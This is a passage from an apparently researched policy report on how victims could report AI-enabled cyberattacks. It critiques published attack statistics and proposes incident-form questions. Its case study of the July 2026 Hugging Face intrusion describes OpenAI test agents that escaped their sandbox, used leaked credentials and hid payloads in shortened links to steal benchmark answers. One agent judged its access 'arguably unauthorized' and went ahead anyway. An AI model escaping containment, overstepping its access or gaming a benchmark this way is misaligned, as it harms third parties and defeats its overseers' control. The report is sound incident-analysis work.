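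In other ways the figure is too low. One of the 12 samples, a fake recipe application, reached more than 50 organisations, so the 12 represent many more than 12 attempted attacks. A count of files also misses an agent that logs in with a stolen password, and CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025. Unit 42 published its figures in August 2026, but its data from customers' machines end in June 2025, before CERT-UA found LAMEHUG and before Anthropic detected GTG-1002. The 3% is the share of collected samples that reached customers. Estimating how many attacks use AI would require a count of all the malware on the same machines.

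The IBM figure is closer to a share of attacks, but it relies on victims' judgement. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) describes organisations that "reported experiencing" such attacks. Deepfake impersonation was the most common type, at 45%, followed by AI-enabled malware at 19% and phishing at 17%. Victims are poor judges of AI-written phishing and of deepfakes, as the experiments with cloned voices showed. In IT Brew's *AI powers a 12% YOY increase in data breach costs*, Patrick Fussell of IBM's X-Force research team distinguished visible AI tactics, such as deepfakes and AI-crafted malware, from hidden ones. A survey of victims mostly captures the visible kind.

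The 56% rise may compare two different groups. It is the increase from 16%, in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), to the newer figure of 25%. IBM described the 16% as a share of all breaches, but the 25% as a share of malicious breaches, which exclude accidents. If half of all breaches were malicious, 16% of all breaches would be 32% of malicious ones, and the trend would be downward. IBM may have used the same base in both years and changed only the wording. Its UK announcement describes the newer figure in a third way, as a share of organisations.

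With the same base in both years, the rise is probably too large to be sampling error, but victims' mistakes could still explain it. Suppose 12% of breaches were AI-enabled in both years, and victims recognised 60% of those. If they also wrongly blamed AI for 10% of the other breaches in the first year, they would report AI in 16% of all breaches. If publicity about AI attacks raised that error rate to 20% in the second year, they would report 25%. Nobody has measured how often victims make this mistake, so the Rogan and Gladen correction cannot show whether AI-enabled attacks increased.

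In a separate IBM figure, more than 20% of organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) calls these breaches "AI-related", which could be confused with "AI-enabled". Adding this figure to the one for AI-enabled breaches would mix attacks that target AI with attacks that use it.

CrowdStrike's 89% figure is based on who the attackers are, so an attack by a group known to use AI can count even if AI played no part in it. For example, CrowdStrike recorded 198 intrusions in 2025 by PUNK SPIDER, a ransomware group that has run scripts written by Gemini. That was a rise of 134%, and CrowdStrike's chart of AI threats gives the same increase for the group. The chart therefore appears to include all the group's intrusions, whether or not anyone found an AI-written script in them.

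CrowdStrike does not give the number of attacks behind the 89%, or the rise among groups that don't use AI. Without the second figure, the 89% cannot show that AI caused the growth. Busy groups may be more likely to try new tools, and analysts who see a group more often have more chances to catch it using AI. CrowdStrike judges that AI mostly improves established methods.

A headline in CrowdStrike's own press release soon dropped the distinction, reading "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents then recorded the report itself as an incident, under the title *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes*, with an AI-generated summary that repeats the 89%. Anyone using the monitor's entries to count attacks would therefore include a marketing statistic in the total.

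Verizon's main data come from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) counts more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, and acknowledges that details of individual cases are often missing. Verizon sorts attackers' actions into categories such as hacking, malware and social attacks, but has no category for AI. It also asks whether victims would notice that an attacker had used AI.

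For its section on AI, Verizon turned to Anthropic's records instead. Most of the techniques banned users sought help with were familiar, and the median technique already had 55 known malicious programs or tools that used it. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. The results overlap heavily with the study of 832 banned accounts, because Guru and colleagues gave Verizon 11 months of the same data. The two publications should not be treated as independent support for each other, for the same reason that the signals from comments and emoji should not be multiplied together.

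Verizon also compared Anthropic's records with its own. Phishing made up 44% of the network break-in methods that attackers sought Claude's help with, but its share of intrusions in Verizon's data has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful. The data are also consistent with attackers using AI to write emails they used to write themselves, which would raise the number of AI-enabled attacks without changing phishing's share.

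Some readers nevertheless came away with a percentage for AI-enabled attacks. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw, with or without AI, but its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), added the words "in an AI world". The Chinese broadcaster CGTN ran the story as *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026). The full headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, attaches the 31% to AI-assisted attacks. National teams are among the bodies most likely to advise victims on a prior. If the true share were 5%, a victim who found tutorial-like comments and started from 31% would put the chance of AI at 73% instead of 24%.

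## Writing the AI questions into the report

Published figures on AI-enabled attacks differ partly because each depends on someone's judgment that AI was involved, and readers rarely learn what evidence that person had. An incident report can record the victim's observations separately from the conclusion about AI, so that analysts can reassess that conclusion later.

### Templates that already exist

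Several groups have published templates for reporting AI incidents, but most are better suited to companies whose own AI systems caused harm than to companies attacked with AI.

The OECD's template is the broadest. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 candidate questions to 29, seven of them mandatory. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes harm from the "use" of an AI system, so a ransomware attack by an AI agent qualifies. One mandatory question is how the AI system relates to the incident. The possible answers do not include "unknown", and one of them combines overreliance on AI with intentional misuse, so a clerk who trusted a chatbot too much and a criminal who attacked with one would get the same answer. The template has no place for a confidence grade.

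*When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that the template lacks information that security teams need and suggests adding fields, such as one that classifies the vulnerability. The post distinguishes attacks on AI from attacks made with it, but its suggested fields mainly serve reports of attacks on AI, as does the taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes that reports on compromised AI agents record what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and how it delegated tasks. A hospital attacked by someone else's agent has none of that information. *FLARE-AI* (2026), an audit of existing AI incident forms, checks whether they collect an attacker's tactics, but only tactics for exploiting a flaw in an AI system.

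*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a template from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists "intentional abuse by user" among the causes of harm and would make companies report near misses too. An AI company could therefore use it to report an AI-enabled attack by one of its users. But the template also asks for technical documents about the AI system, which a victim could not supply. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires the model's name and version. Its list of suspected causes includes "user behaviour" and "external factors", but no attacker.

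*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses ten cases to try out an eight-step test for deciding which incidents need international attention. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign qualified immediately. The first step is to determine whether AI was a cause, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, was eventually discarded. That may be reasonable for international alerts, but a cyber reporting regime that worked this way would lose most of its cases, because few victims can establish AI involvement in the first days.

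Legislatures have concentrated on model developers. Sidhu and colleagues compare California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach causing real harm to 10,000 people could fall below California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Neither law would require anything from the hospital.

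Six of the nine public databases that Bieringer and colleagues compared in 2024 included attacks made with AI, but most relied on news stories and research papers, so they could not include attacks that never became public. The best known, the AI Incident Database, held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). One of its classification schemes lets the people who classify incidents attach a confidence level and quote the supporting text. A cyber incident report could use the same method.

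### One box or several questions

A single yes/no box takes seconds to complete, and anyone can answer it. But a "yes" could mean anything from an AI-translated email to an AI agent that ran the whole intrusion, and the authority could not check the reason for the answer. A long questionnaire would solve that problem but take responders away from their work.

Conditional questions, which CISA's form already uses, are a good compromise. Suppose everyone gets four AI questions that take two minutes, and one reporter in five gets four more that take ten minutes. The average report would then take four minutes longer, while CISA's whole form takes about 30 minutes.

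### Required, with "unknown" as an answer

If the AI questions are optional, victims with a forensic team or a dramatic story will answer more often, and the authority won't know what a blank means. If the questions are compulsory and offer only "yes" and "no", responders who don't yet know the answer will have to guess. It is better to require an answer from everyone and always accept "unknown". The CIRCIA proposal already lets an initial report state "unknown at this time" for facts that are still emerging, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Sidhu and colleagues go further and have reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown.

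Busy reporters may choose "unknown" every time because it is the quickest answer. A second question, on whether anyone looked for signs of AI, separates incidents that nobody checked from those in which a full search found nothing. The question on whether the attacker used AI should not offer "no" as an answer, because a victim cannot rule out that the attacker used a model in preparation.

### Who should answer

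The victim knows which machines failed and who took the phone call, but may never have seen AI-written malware. A forensic firm has the evidence and the experience, though it may also sell products that defend against AI attacks. The authority can compare reports from many victims, but it has few investigators and no access to the machines.

The victim or its forensic firm reports the signals and gives a first grade, and the form records which of them chose it. The authority enters its own grade in a separate field, leaving the original in place so that analysts can see how often the two differ. CISA's draft already lets a law firm or response firm file for a victim that has authorised it. A practical reason to allow this, according to the Cyber Threat Alliance and Institute for Security and Technology, is that victims should not file from a network that an intruder may still be watching.

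### A model set of questions

The table assumes three reports, due after 24 hours, 72 hours and about a month, as under NIS2.

| Question | Answers | Early notice | 72-hour notice | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What evidence have you saved? | Memory, disk images, command logs, network logs, malicious files, original messages and recordings; nothing yet | Required | Update | Update |
| 2. Has anyone looked for signs of AI? | Not yet; in part; fully; the name of whoever looked | – | Required | Required |
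| 3. How sure are you that the attacker used AI? | Unknown, suspected, probable, confirmed | – | Required | Required |
| 4. May the authority send selected traces to model providers? | Yes; only those listed; no | – | Required | Update |
| 5. How did the attacker use AI? | To prepare; in a message, voice or video; in malware that calls a model; as an agent inside the network; an AI system that nobody told to attack; cannot tell | – | If above "unknown" | If above "unknown" |
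| 6. What did you observe? | A list of signals, with the file or log entry for each | – | If above "unknown" | If above "unknown" |
| 7. At which stages of the attack? | Tactics from the MITRE catalogue, with its version | – | Optional | If above "unknown" |
| 8. Which model or provider, and how do you know? | Name, version and where the name came from; unknown | – | Optional | If above "unknown" |

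The list for question 6 would include:

- a chatbot's reply left in a file
- a prompt, access key or provider's address inside malware
- a login as a user who never existed
- commands that respond to new discoveries faster than a person could type
- an apparently cloned voice or faked video
- a warning from a model provider or the police
- anything else, in the reporter's own words

The AI questions leave out fluent writing, which is too common to help identify AI use. Reporters should state what they saw without explaining it, because an observation such as "Every line of the script has a comment" is still useful if an explanation for it turns out to be wrong.

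An attack may involve AI in more than one way. A reporter who suspects both a cloned voice and an AI-written script should answer questions 3 and 5 to 8 separately for each, because the evidence for one may be much better than for the other.

The early notice contains only the question about saved evidence because some evidence, such as the contents of a server's memory or a phone recording, may not survive until the next report. The question also reminds victims to save things they might not have considered evidence. A regime with a deadline of one or six hours could use a printed reminder instead.

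The 72-hour notice should include consent because providers may delete an attacker's prompts within 30 days. Victims can name the model later, since they will usually learn it only from malware or a provider.

### A ransomware attack on a regional hospital

A hypothetical 300-bed hospital has to report under NIS2. On Thursday 28 January 2027, a caller who sounds like one of its surgeons asks the IT helpdesk to reset the surgeon's password. The clerk resets it without calling back. At 05:40 on Monday 1 February, the night staff find the patient records encrypted and a ransom note on the screens. The hospital sends its early notice on Tuesday and its fuller notice on Thursday.

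| Question | Tuesday 2 February | Thursday 4 February | Thursday 4 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence saved | Ransom note, memory of two servers, recording of the helpdesk call | Also network logs and six disk images | Also disk images of all 31 affected servers |
| Anyone looked? | – | In part: forensic firm, 2 of 31 servers | Fully: forensic firm |
| Grade | – | Script: suspected | Script: probable. Voice: suspected |
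| Kind of use | – | To prepare | To prepare; cloned voice |
| Signals | – | Part of a script that deleted backups, with a comment on every line | The whole script, which names the hospital's backup server and ends with a chatbot's offer to adapt it; a detector's score for the call |
| Stages | – | Left blank | Voice: initial access. Script: impact |
| Model or provider | – | Unknown | Unknown; three providers found no match |
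| Consent | – | Yes: the backup server's name and the script | No change |

The phone system deletes recordings after seven days. Because of the question in Tuesday's notice, the helpdesk manager saves the call two days before the deadline. The caller was certainly an impostor, since the surgeon was operating at the time, but the detector's score alone is only enough to report a cloned voice as "suspected".

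The script's grade rises because the forensic firm recovers the rest of the file, including the chatbot's reply. The grade does not fall when the providers find no match, because the attacker may have used an open-weight model. If the attacker used a hosted model on 28 January, the provider might have deleted the prompts by 27 February. The hospital consented on 4 February, so the authority had 23 days to ask. If the question had appeared only in the final report, it would have been five days too late.

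The final report finds that the attackers got in because a clerk reset a password without calling back. They probably used AI to write the script that destroyed the backups, and may have used it to produce the caller's voice. These findings are more modest than the claim the hospital's director may want to give the local newspaper, that AI defeated the hospital's defences. Other hospitals can act on the password finding immediately, whether or not the voice was a clone.

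### Objections about burden and sensitive detail

American companies have spent two years arguing that CISA wants too much information. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, lists the main complaints about the CIRCIA proposal, which were that it covered too many companies, would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, did little to align with other rules and collected sensitive information from victims. According to HAP, Pennsylvania's hospital association, the American Hospital Association called the proposal redundant and objected to "adding unnecessary burden" while a hospital is trying to care for patients without its electronic systems.

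CISA heard the same complaints at town halls in June 2026, which 1,200 people from critical infrastructure attended. Samantha Burch of the health insurers' association AHIP urged CISA to "seek to collect the least amount of information possible", CyberScoop reported in *Industry's message on CIRCIA*. Many speakers wanted reports to leave out the victim's security measures. Nobody quoted in the article asked for a question about AI, although one industry source said AI had "fundamentally changed the playing field" since Congress passed the law.

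*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that some speakers also warned that CISA would hold details of many companies' system designs, defences and unrepaired flaws in one place, and that an intruder who stole them would have a guide to American infrastructure. CISA replied that companies could add details in supplemental reports, and seemed open to asking for less.

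The model questions add little to that danger. None concerns the victim's defences, and the first asks only for the types of evidence saved, so the victim does not have to submit its logs. The names of internal servers are the most sensitive item, and the victim can share only a few or none. The burden on victims is a more serious concern. A small hospital without a forensic firm can answer the first four questions in a few minutes, but if it suspects AI, it will have to find the supporting log entry while its staff are still restoring systems. An authority could reasonably let such a hospital answer questions 5 and 6 in the final report.

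If reports left out all information about defences, the authority would find it harder to recognise a company that blamed AI for its own neglect. CISA's draft form partly solves this problem. Victims list the flaws that the attacker exploited by their public ID numbers, and analysts can then look up how long a fix had been available, without needing a description of the company's current defences.

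### How the answers go wrong

Some wrong answers will be honest mistakes, and others will serve the reporter's interests. Each kind should leave a pattern that an authority can look for once it has a few hundred reports.

| Problem | Pattern in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing under time pressure | Grades above "unknown" when nobody has looked; many grades that fall by the final report | Accept a higher grade only with a signal |
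| AI as an excuse for poor security | Claims of AI concentrated in attacks that used old, repairable flaws | Ask about the cause separately; audit |
| Vendors' marketing | One forensic firm finds AI far more often than others in similar attacks | Record the firm's name; audit |
| Fear of liability | Many final reports that remain "unknown" after a full examination, especially those that law firms file | Legal protection |
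| Over-reporting | A sudden rise in minor incidents with only weak signals | Keep AI out of the reporting threshold |
| Ageing categories | A growing share of "other" and "cannot tell" | Revise the lists and number each version |

These patterns are reasons to investigate but do not prove anything by themselves. Attackers use AI to search for known flaws, so AI-enabled attacks may really be more common among companies that were slow to fix them. A forensic firm may find more AI use because it has better analysts or takes harder cases. "Unknown" is often the correct result of a full examination.

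Audits can separate these explanations. An authority could use the same random sample of reports that it would investigate each year to correct its count, if the forensic teams have no connection to the victim's own firm. If auditors examined 50 "unknown" reports and found probable AI use in five, the true share among all "unknown" reports would probably be between about 3% and 22%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but audits cost money and take up victims' time months after the attack, so the authority should keep the sample small and tell reporters in advance that it might choose them.

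Victims will not give auditors or authorities candid answers if they expect those answers to be used against them. CIRCIA exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests, preserves legal privilege and bars regulators from taking enforcement action based on a report's contents, as Fein and colleagues note. An AI question on the same form should receive the same protection. Under NIS2, notifying must not in itself increase a company's liability. International aviation rules similarly require investigators to study near misses on a no-blame basis, according to Gomez and colleagues. The protection should cover a grade that turns out to be wrong, but not one that the reporter knew was false, because otherwise companies could invent AI attacks and still be protected.

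Who receives the answers also affects how candid reporters are. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the receiving body, the method of enforcement and the anonymity of reporters as separate design choices. An authority could therefore send the answers to the AI questions to the team that warns other organisations and keep them from the staff who decide on fines.

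Over-reporting is the problem companies fear most. At one town hall, the security chief of a Nebraska power company worried about having to report "every time some foreign entity tickles our firewall". The model questions avoid this because they appear only on reports an organisation already has to file. If a law made AI use alone enough to require a report, many companies would report every odd email to be safe.

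The lists will need revision because attackers' use of AI changes quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based list from before the current generation of language models would now put most incidents under "other". A category can also become too broad. If agents become routine, "an agent inside the network" may cover so many attacks that it has to be split. Each revision breaks the comparison with earlier years, but analysts can restore it by classifying one year's sample under both the old and the new lists. If the same 100 reports contain 30 agent attacks under the old wording and 24 under the new, a fall of a fifth in the next year's figure may be due to the new wording alone.

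## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, reported stage by stage

An intrusion at Hugging Face, the platform that hosts open-weight models, is a good test of these questions because both the victim and OpenAI, whose models carried it out, have published detailed accounts. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and, though nobody had told them to attack another company, broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

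### What was known on each date

| Date in 2026 | Event | Public knowledge of the AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The agents are active | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | An AI agent, model unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data | No change |
| 20 July | The companies realise that they are investigating the same incident | No change |
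| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | The agents' actions in detail |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and independent reviewers publish theirs | Hundreds of agents; the unreleased model did most of the work |
| 25 September | Outside researchers publish more than 80,000 of the agents' payloads | Code that the agents had left on public websites |

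Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an online replay of the attack, counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The first action came at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, the highest of which was 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July.

Even the start date would be hard to report on a form. On 9 July the agents were working from a server belonging to another cloud company's customer, and OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. CISA asks on its form when the attacker first gained access, so 11 July is the better answer, but a reporter copying from Hugging Face's timeline would probably write 9 July.

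The start of the reporting clock is also uncertain. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so Monday 13 July is a reasonable date for when it became aware. But TryHackMe, a cybersecurity training company, says the detection system's alert was not rated critical enough to page the on-call team. If the alert came at the weekend, an authority might start the clock then, as the Irish regulator did when Twitter's staff were slow to pass on a breach.

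The account of the damage also changed. The first notice mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and left open whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The July timeline, quoted at length in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), added that the agents had read five customer datasets that appeared to be connected to the test. OpenAI's report added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and modified code in a private repository, though nobody merged or released the change. Hugging Face had been right that its published software was clean, but Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such a finding does not prove that the intruder was unable to change anything.

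### Why Hugging Face concluded that it was an agent

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company saw many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and a command channel that moved itself between public web services. The intruder's tools also seemed to be built on a harness for AI security research.

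The attack's pace alone would not have justified the conclusion that it was AI-enabled, because a script or a team working in shifts could have kept it up. The recovered actions average one every 22 seconds over the whole period and one every 11 seconds on the busiest day. The techniques were not distinctive either, since Elastic matched each stage to existing detection rules. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies the operator's speed and autonomy as what was new. As with GTG-1002, a list of MITRE techniques would have made the attack look ordinary.

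Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims get. While stopping the attack, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside server and matched them to the company's own records. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face mentioned a log of more than 17,000 events, close to the final count, so it probably had these logs by then. By 27 July it had found shell commands in them, as well as submissions to an evaluation, which an ordinary criminal would have no reason to make.

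Those logs recorded what the agents did, but not the prompts and replies that would show a model was involved. On the evidence Hugging Face had published by 16 July, the right grade was "probable". The company stated its conclusion without qualification and turned out to be correct, perhaps because it had seen more evidence than it published.

Other behaviour was harder to interpret. The first notice described separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies an intruder trying to mislead. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later said most of the actions had simply failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that the agent had made all its destructive cloud requests in a mode that only simulates the result. A careful human tester would do the same, so this was weak evidence of AI, but it was consistent with an intruder that was looking for something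 rather than trying to cause damage.

### Why it could not name the model

Hugging Face could see the commands arriving, but the prompts and replies that produced them were in OpenAI's records. The agents worked through public websites and other people's servers, so the logs showed the addresses of those services. The harness was only a partial clue. Comparing the agents' style with samples from known models, as Pasquini and colleagues did with their decoys, could not have identified a prototype that nobody outside OpenAI had used.

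The notice of 16 July listed two possibilities, "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". Both were wrong, because the developer itself was running the models in a test that had deliberately reduced their refusals. If a form had made Hugging Face choose between a hosted and an open-weight model, the company would have had to guess, and the authority would have recorded either a criminal misusing a hosted model or an open-weight model that nobody could trace.

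### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. According to OpenAI's report, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

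When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI was concerned that it might be a victim. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask about OpenAI's data. The notice contained no indicators of compromise, so OpenAI had none to compare with its records.

On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them, which is how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the intrusion, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

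OpenAI's report treats the two matching credentials as making a link possible. They were not conclusive, because several thieves can find the same leaked credential. Hugging Face then said its own investigation had found the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same third-party storage account. An outsider was unlikely to have the credentials, the server name and the storage account. OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

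METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, reviewed the models' behaviour, but Redwood Research notes that their remit did not include OpenAI's investigation. What is known about the discovery therefore rests on the accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which agree.

The companies might have found the link sooner. They were already in contact on 17 July, and a short list of indicators would probably have been enough to reveal it if Hugging Face had found the server name by then. An authority that received the list on 16 July and sent it to AI companies could also have brought the link to light. Agents were still working inside OpenAI's systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. Finding the link on 17 July might have prevented that if OpenAI had reacted more firmly than it did in June.

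### The AI questions, filled in

The table below reconstructs the answers from what Hugging Face had published or evidently held by each date. It assumes that Hugging Face became aware of the intrusion on 13 July and that NIS2's deadlines applied, so the fuller notice is due on 16 July and the final report on 16 August.

| Question | 14 July | 16 July | 16 August | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
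| 1. Evidence saved | Platform logs; agents' logs from an outside server | Also the malicious dataset and encrypted payloads | Most payloads deciphered | Many payloads were still on public websites |
| 2. Anyone looked? | – | In part: own staff | Fully: own staff and outside specialists | Fair |
| 3. Grade | – | Probable | Confirmed | Correct |
| 4. Consent to share traces | – | Yes: revoked credentials, server names | No change | Useful only if OpenAI searched its internal tests |
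| 5. Kind of use | – | Agent inside the network | AI system that nobody told to attack | First answer incomplete |
| 6. Signals | – | Swarm of sandboxes; moving command channel; apparent agent harness | Also submissions to an evaluation | Correct |
| 7. Stages | – | Initial access to lateral movement | Also collection and exfiltration | Correct |
| 8. Model or provider | – | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model; source: OpenAI | Missing which model did most |

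Most of the first column is intentionally empty. The early question about evidence would still have mattered here, because Hugging Face soon rebuilt the compromised machines.

The case shows two faults in the questions. Question 3 is about how sure the victim is that "the attacker used AI", but no attacker was using it here. Asking whether AI took part in the intrusion would cover cases with and without an attacker using it. Question 5 mixes what the AI did ("an agent inside the network") with who was behind it ("an AI system that nobody told to attack"), and both were true of this intrusion. Who directed the AI should be a separate question, with "a person", "nobody" and "cannot tell" as answers. Hugging Face would have answered "cannot tell" on 16 July and "nobody" a month later.

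The answer to question 8 should also say where the name came from. As TryHackMe points out, the first notice did not say who was responsible, while the July timeline named OpenAI's models. Hugging Face could add the name because OpenAI had supplied it. A reader who saw only the final version might wrongly conclude that a victim's logs can be used to identify a model.

The final report would have been due ten days before OpenAI's and would have missed the scale of the operation. In correcting its own early coverage of that scale, breached.company (2026) wrote that "it was not one agent, and it was not a weekend". InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated. Redwood Research's figure of roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated may cover a larger group.

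It would also have missed what outsiders found in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* explains that the agents had stored fragments of code in almost a million links on a link-shortening site. The researchers collected the links and reassembled more than 80,000 payloads. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched its own evidence and that it had revoked the credentials in them, but it had not known of this list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

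All these facts emerged within eleven weeks of the intrusion. An authority could ask for one short update three months after any report graded "probable" or "confirmed", which would have captured these facts. This would take little work, since most victims would have nothing to add.

### What OpenAI's records added

OpenAI used its records to identify the models and what each had done. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the unreleased research model drove the main intrusion, while GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

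The records also contained the agents' written reasoning. One agent noted that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and considered the risk, but still gave weight to reaching the solution. A victim's logs would contain only the command that followed. The reasoning supports the finding that no person ordered the attack, and points to a cause that the developer could address. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

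Other victims came to light in the same way when OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident. Its technical report also disclosed that agents had used Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated work. OpenAI found no link between the May activity and the July intrusion, and Hugging Face's notice had not mentioned the May activity.

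A search of customers' accounts would have found none of this, because the agents were running in OpenAI's research environment. If an authority had sent Hugging Face's traces to OpenAI, and OpenAI had searched only its commercial service, it would have honestly reported no match and misled the authority. Requests to AI companies should therefore cover internal tests and training runs, and a reply should state which systems the company searched.

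METR and Redwood Research did some outside checking of OpenAI's records during six days on its premises. They took no payment, though METR (2026) estimates that they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, so their review is stronger evidence about the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July than about anything before or after.

### Commercial models refused to analyse the logs

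Hugging Face wanted AI to help it read more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial providers, which it did not name. The analysis required submitting large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, extract indicators of compromise and decipher most of the encrypted payloads. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. With a 72-hour deadline, saving that much time could let a victim answer question 2 with "in part" instead of "not yet".

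Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face's first attempts with hosted models may have left private server names in those providers' records, so a provider searching for the attacker would need to exclude the company's account.

Simply relaxing the safeguards would help criminals, who already pose as security testers to get past them. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards. Vetting investigators would be better, but it has to happen before an attack. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity only after the intrusion. SANS Internet Storm Center likewise advises organisations not to assume that their response tools will work on real attack material.

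Most hospitals could not run their own large model during an emergency. Their forensic firm could, and it should test the model on old attack logs beforehand. A national response team could also keep a model ready for victims without such a firm. The firm or team would still have to check the model's findings against the original logs, as Hugging Face did with its platform records, because a model's summary of thousands of events can include some that never happened.

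### What made this case unusual

Hugging Face employs people who build AI systems. It used AI to detect the intrusion, recognised within days that an agent was involved, and had the hardware to do its own analysis. A regional hospital with the same traces might have reported a fast, noisy intrusion and answered "unknown" to every question about AI.

The source was even less typical, because OpenAI developed, provided and operated the models and so held all the missing records. It identified itself publicly, joined the investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials. A criminal would not have made that request, and without it Hugging Face's final report might still have read "probable" and "model unknown". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation.

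Schneier argues that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face could not publicly rule out that such a model was responsible. An authority that guessed the wrong country in those days might have started a dispute over an accident in an American laboratory.

Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's involvement in four days because it had found and revoked the stolen credentials before OpenAI called. OpenAI's willingness to cooperate was not enough by itself. Its agents had also flooded RubyGems in May, and outside researchers publicly linked that incident to OpenAI four months later.

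## What model developers must report and what incident data can prove about a model

OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). It filed no formal report on the RubyGems attack, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It is disputed whether OpenAI had to report either incident. The reporting rules for model developers are newer than those for victims, and the American rules for developers cover disasters, not ordinary data breaches.

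### What developers have to report

| Rule | What counts as an incident | First deadline | Recipient | Does a customer's attack on someone else count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
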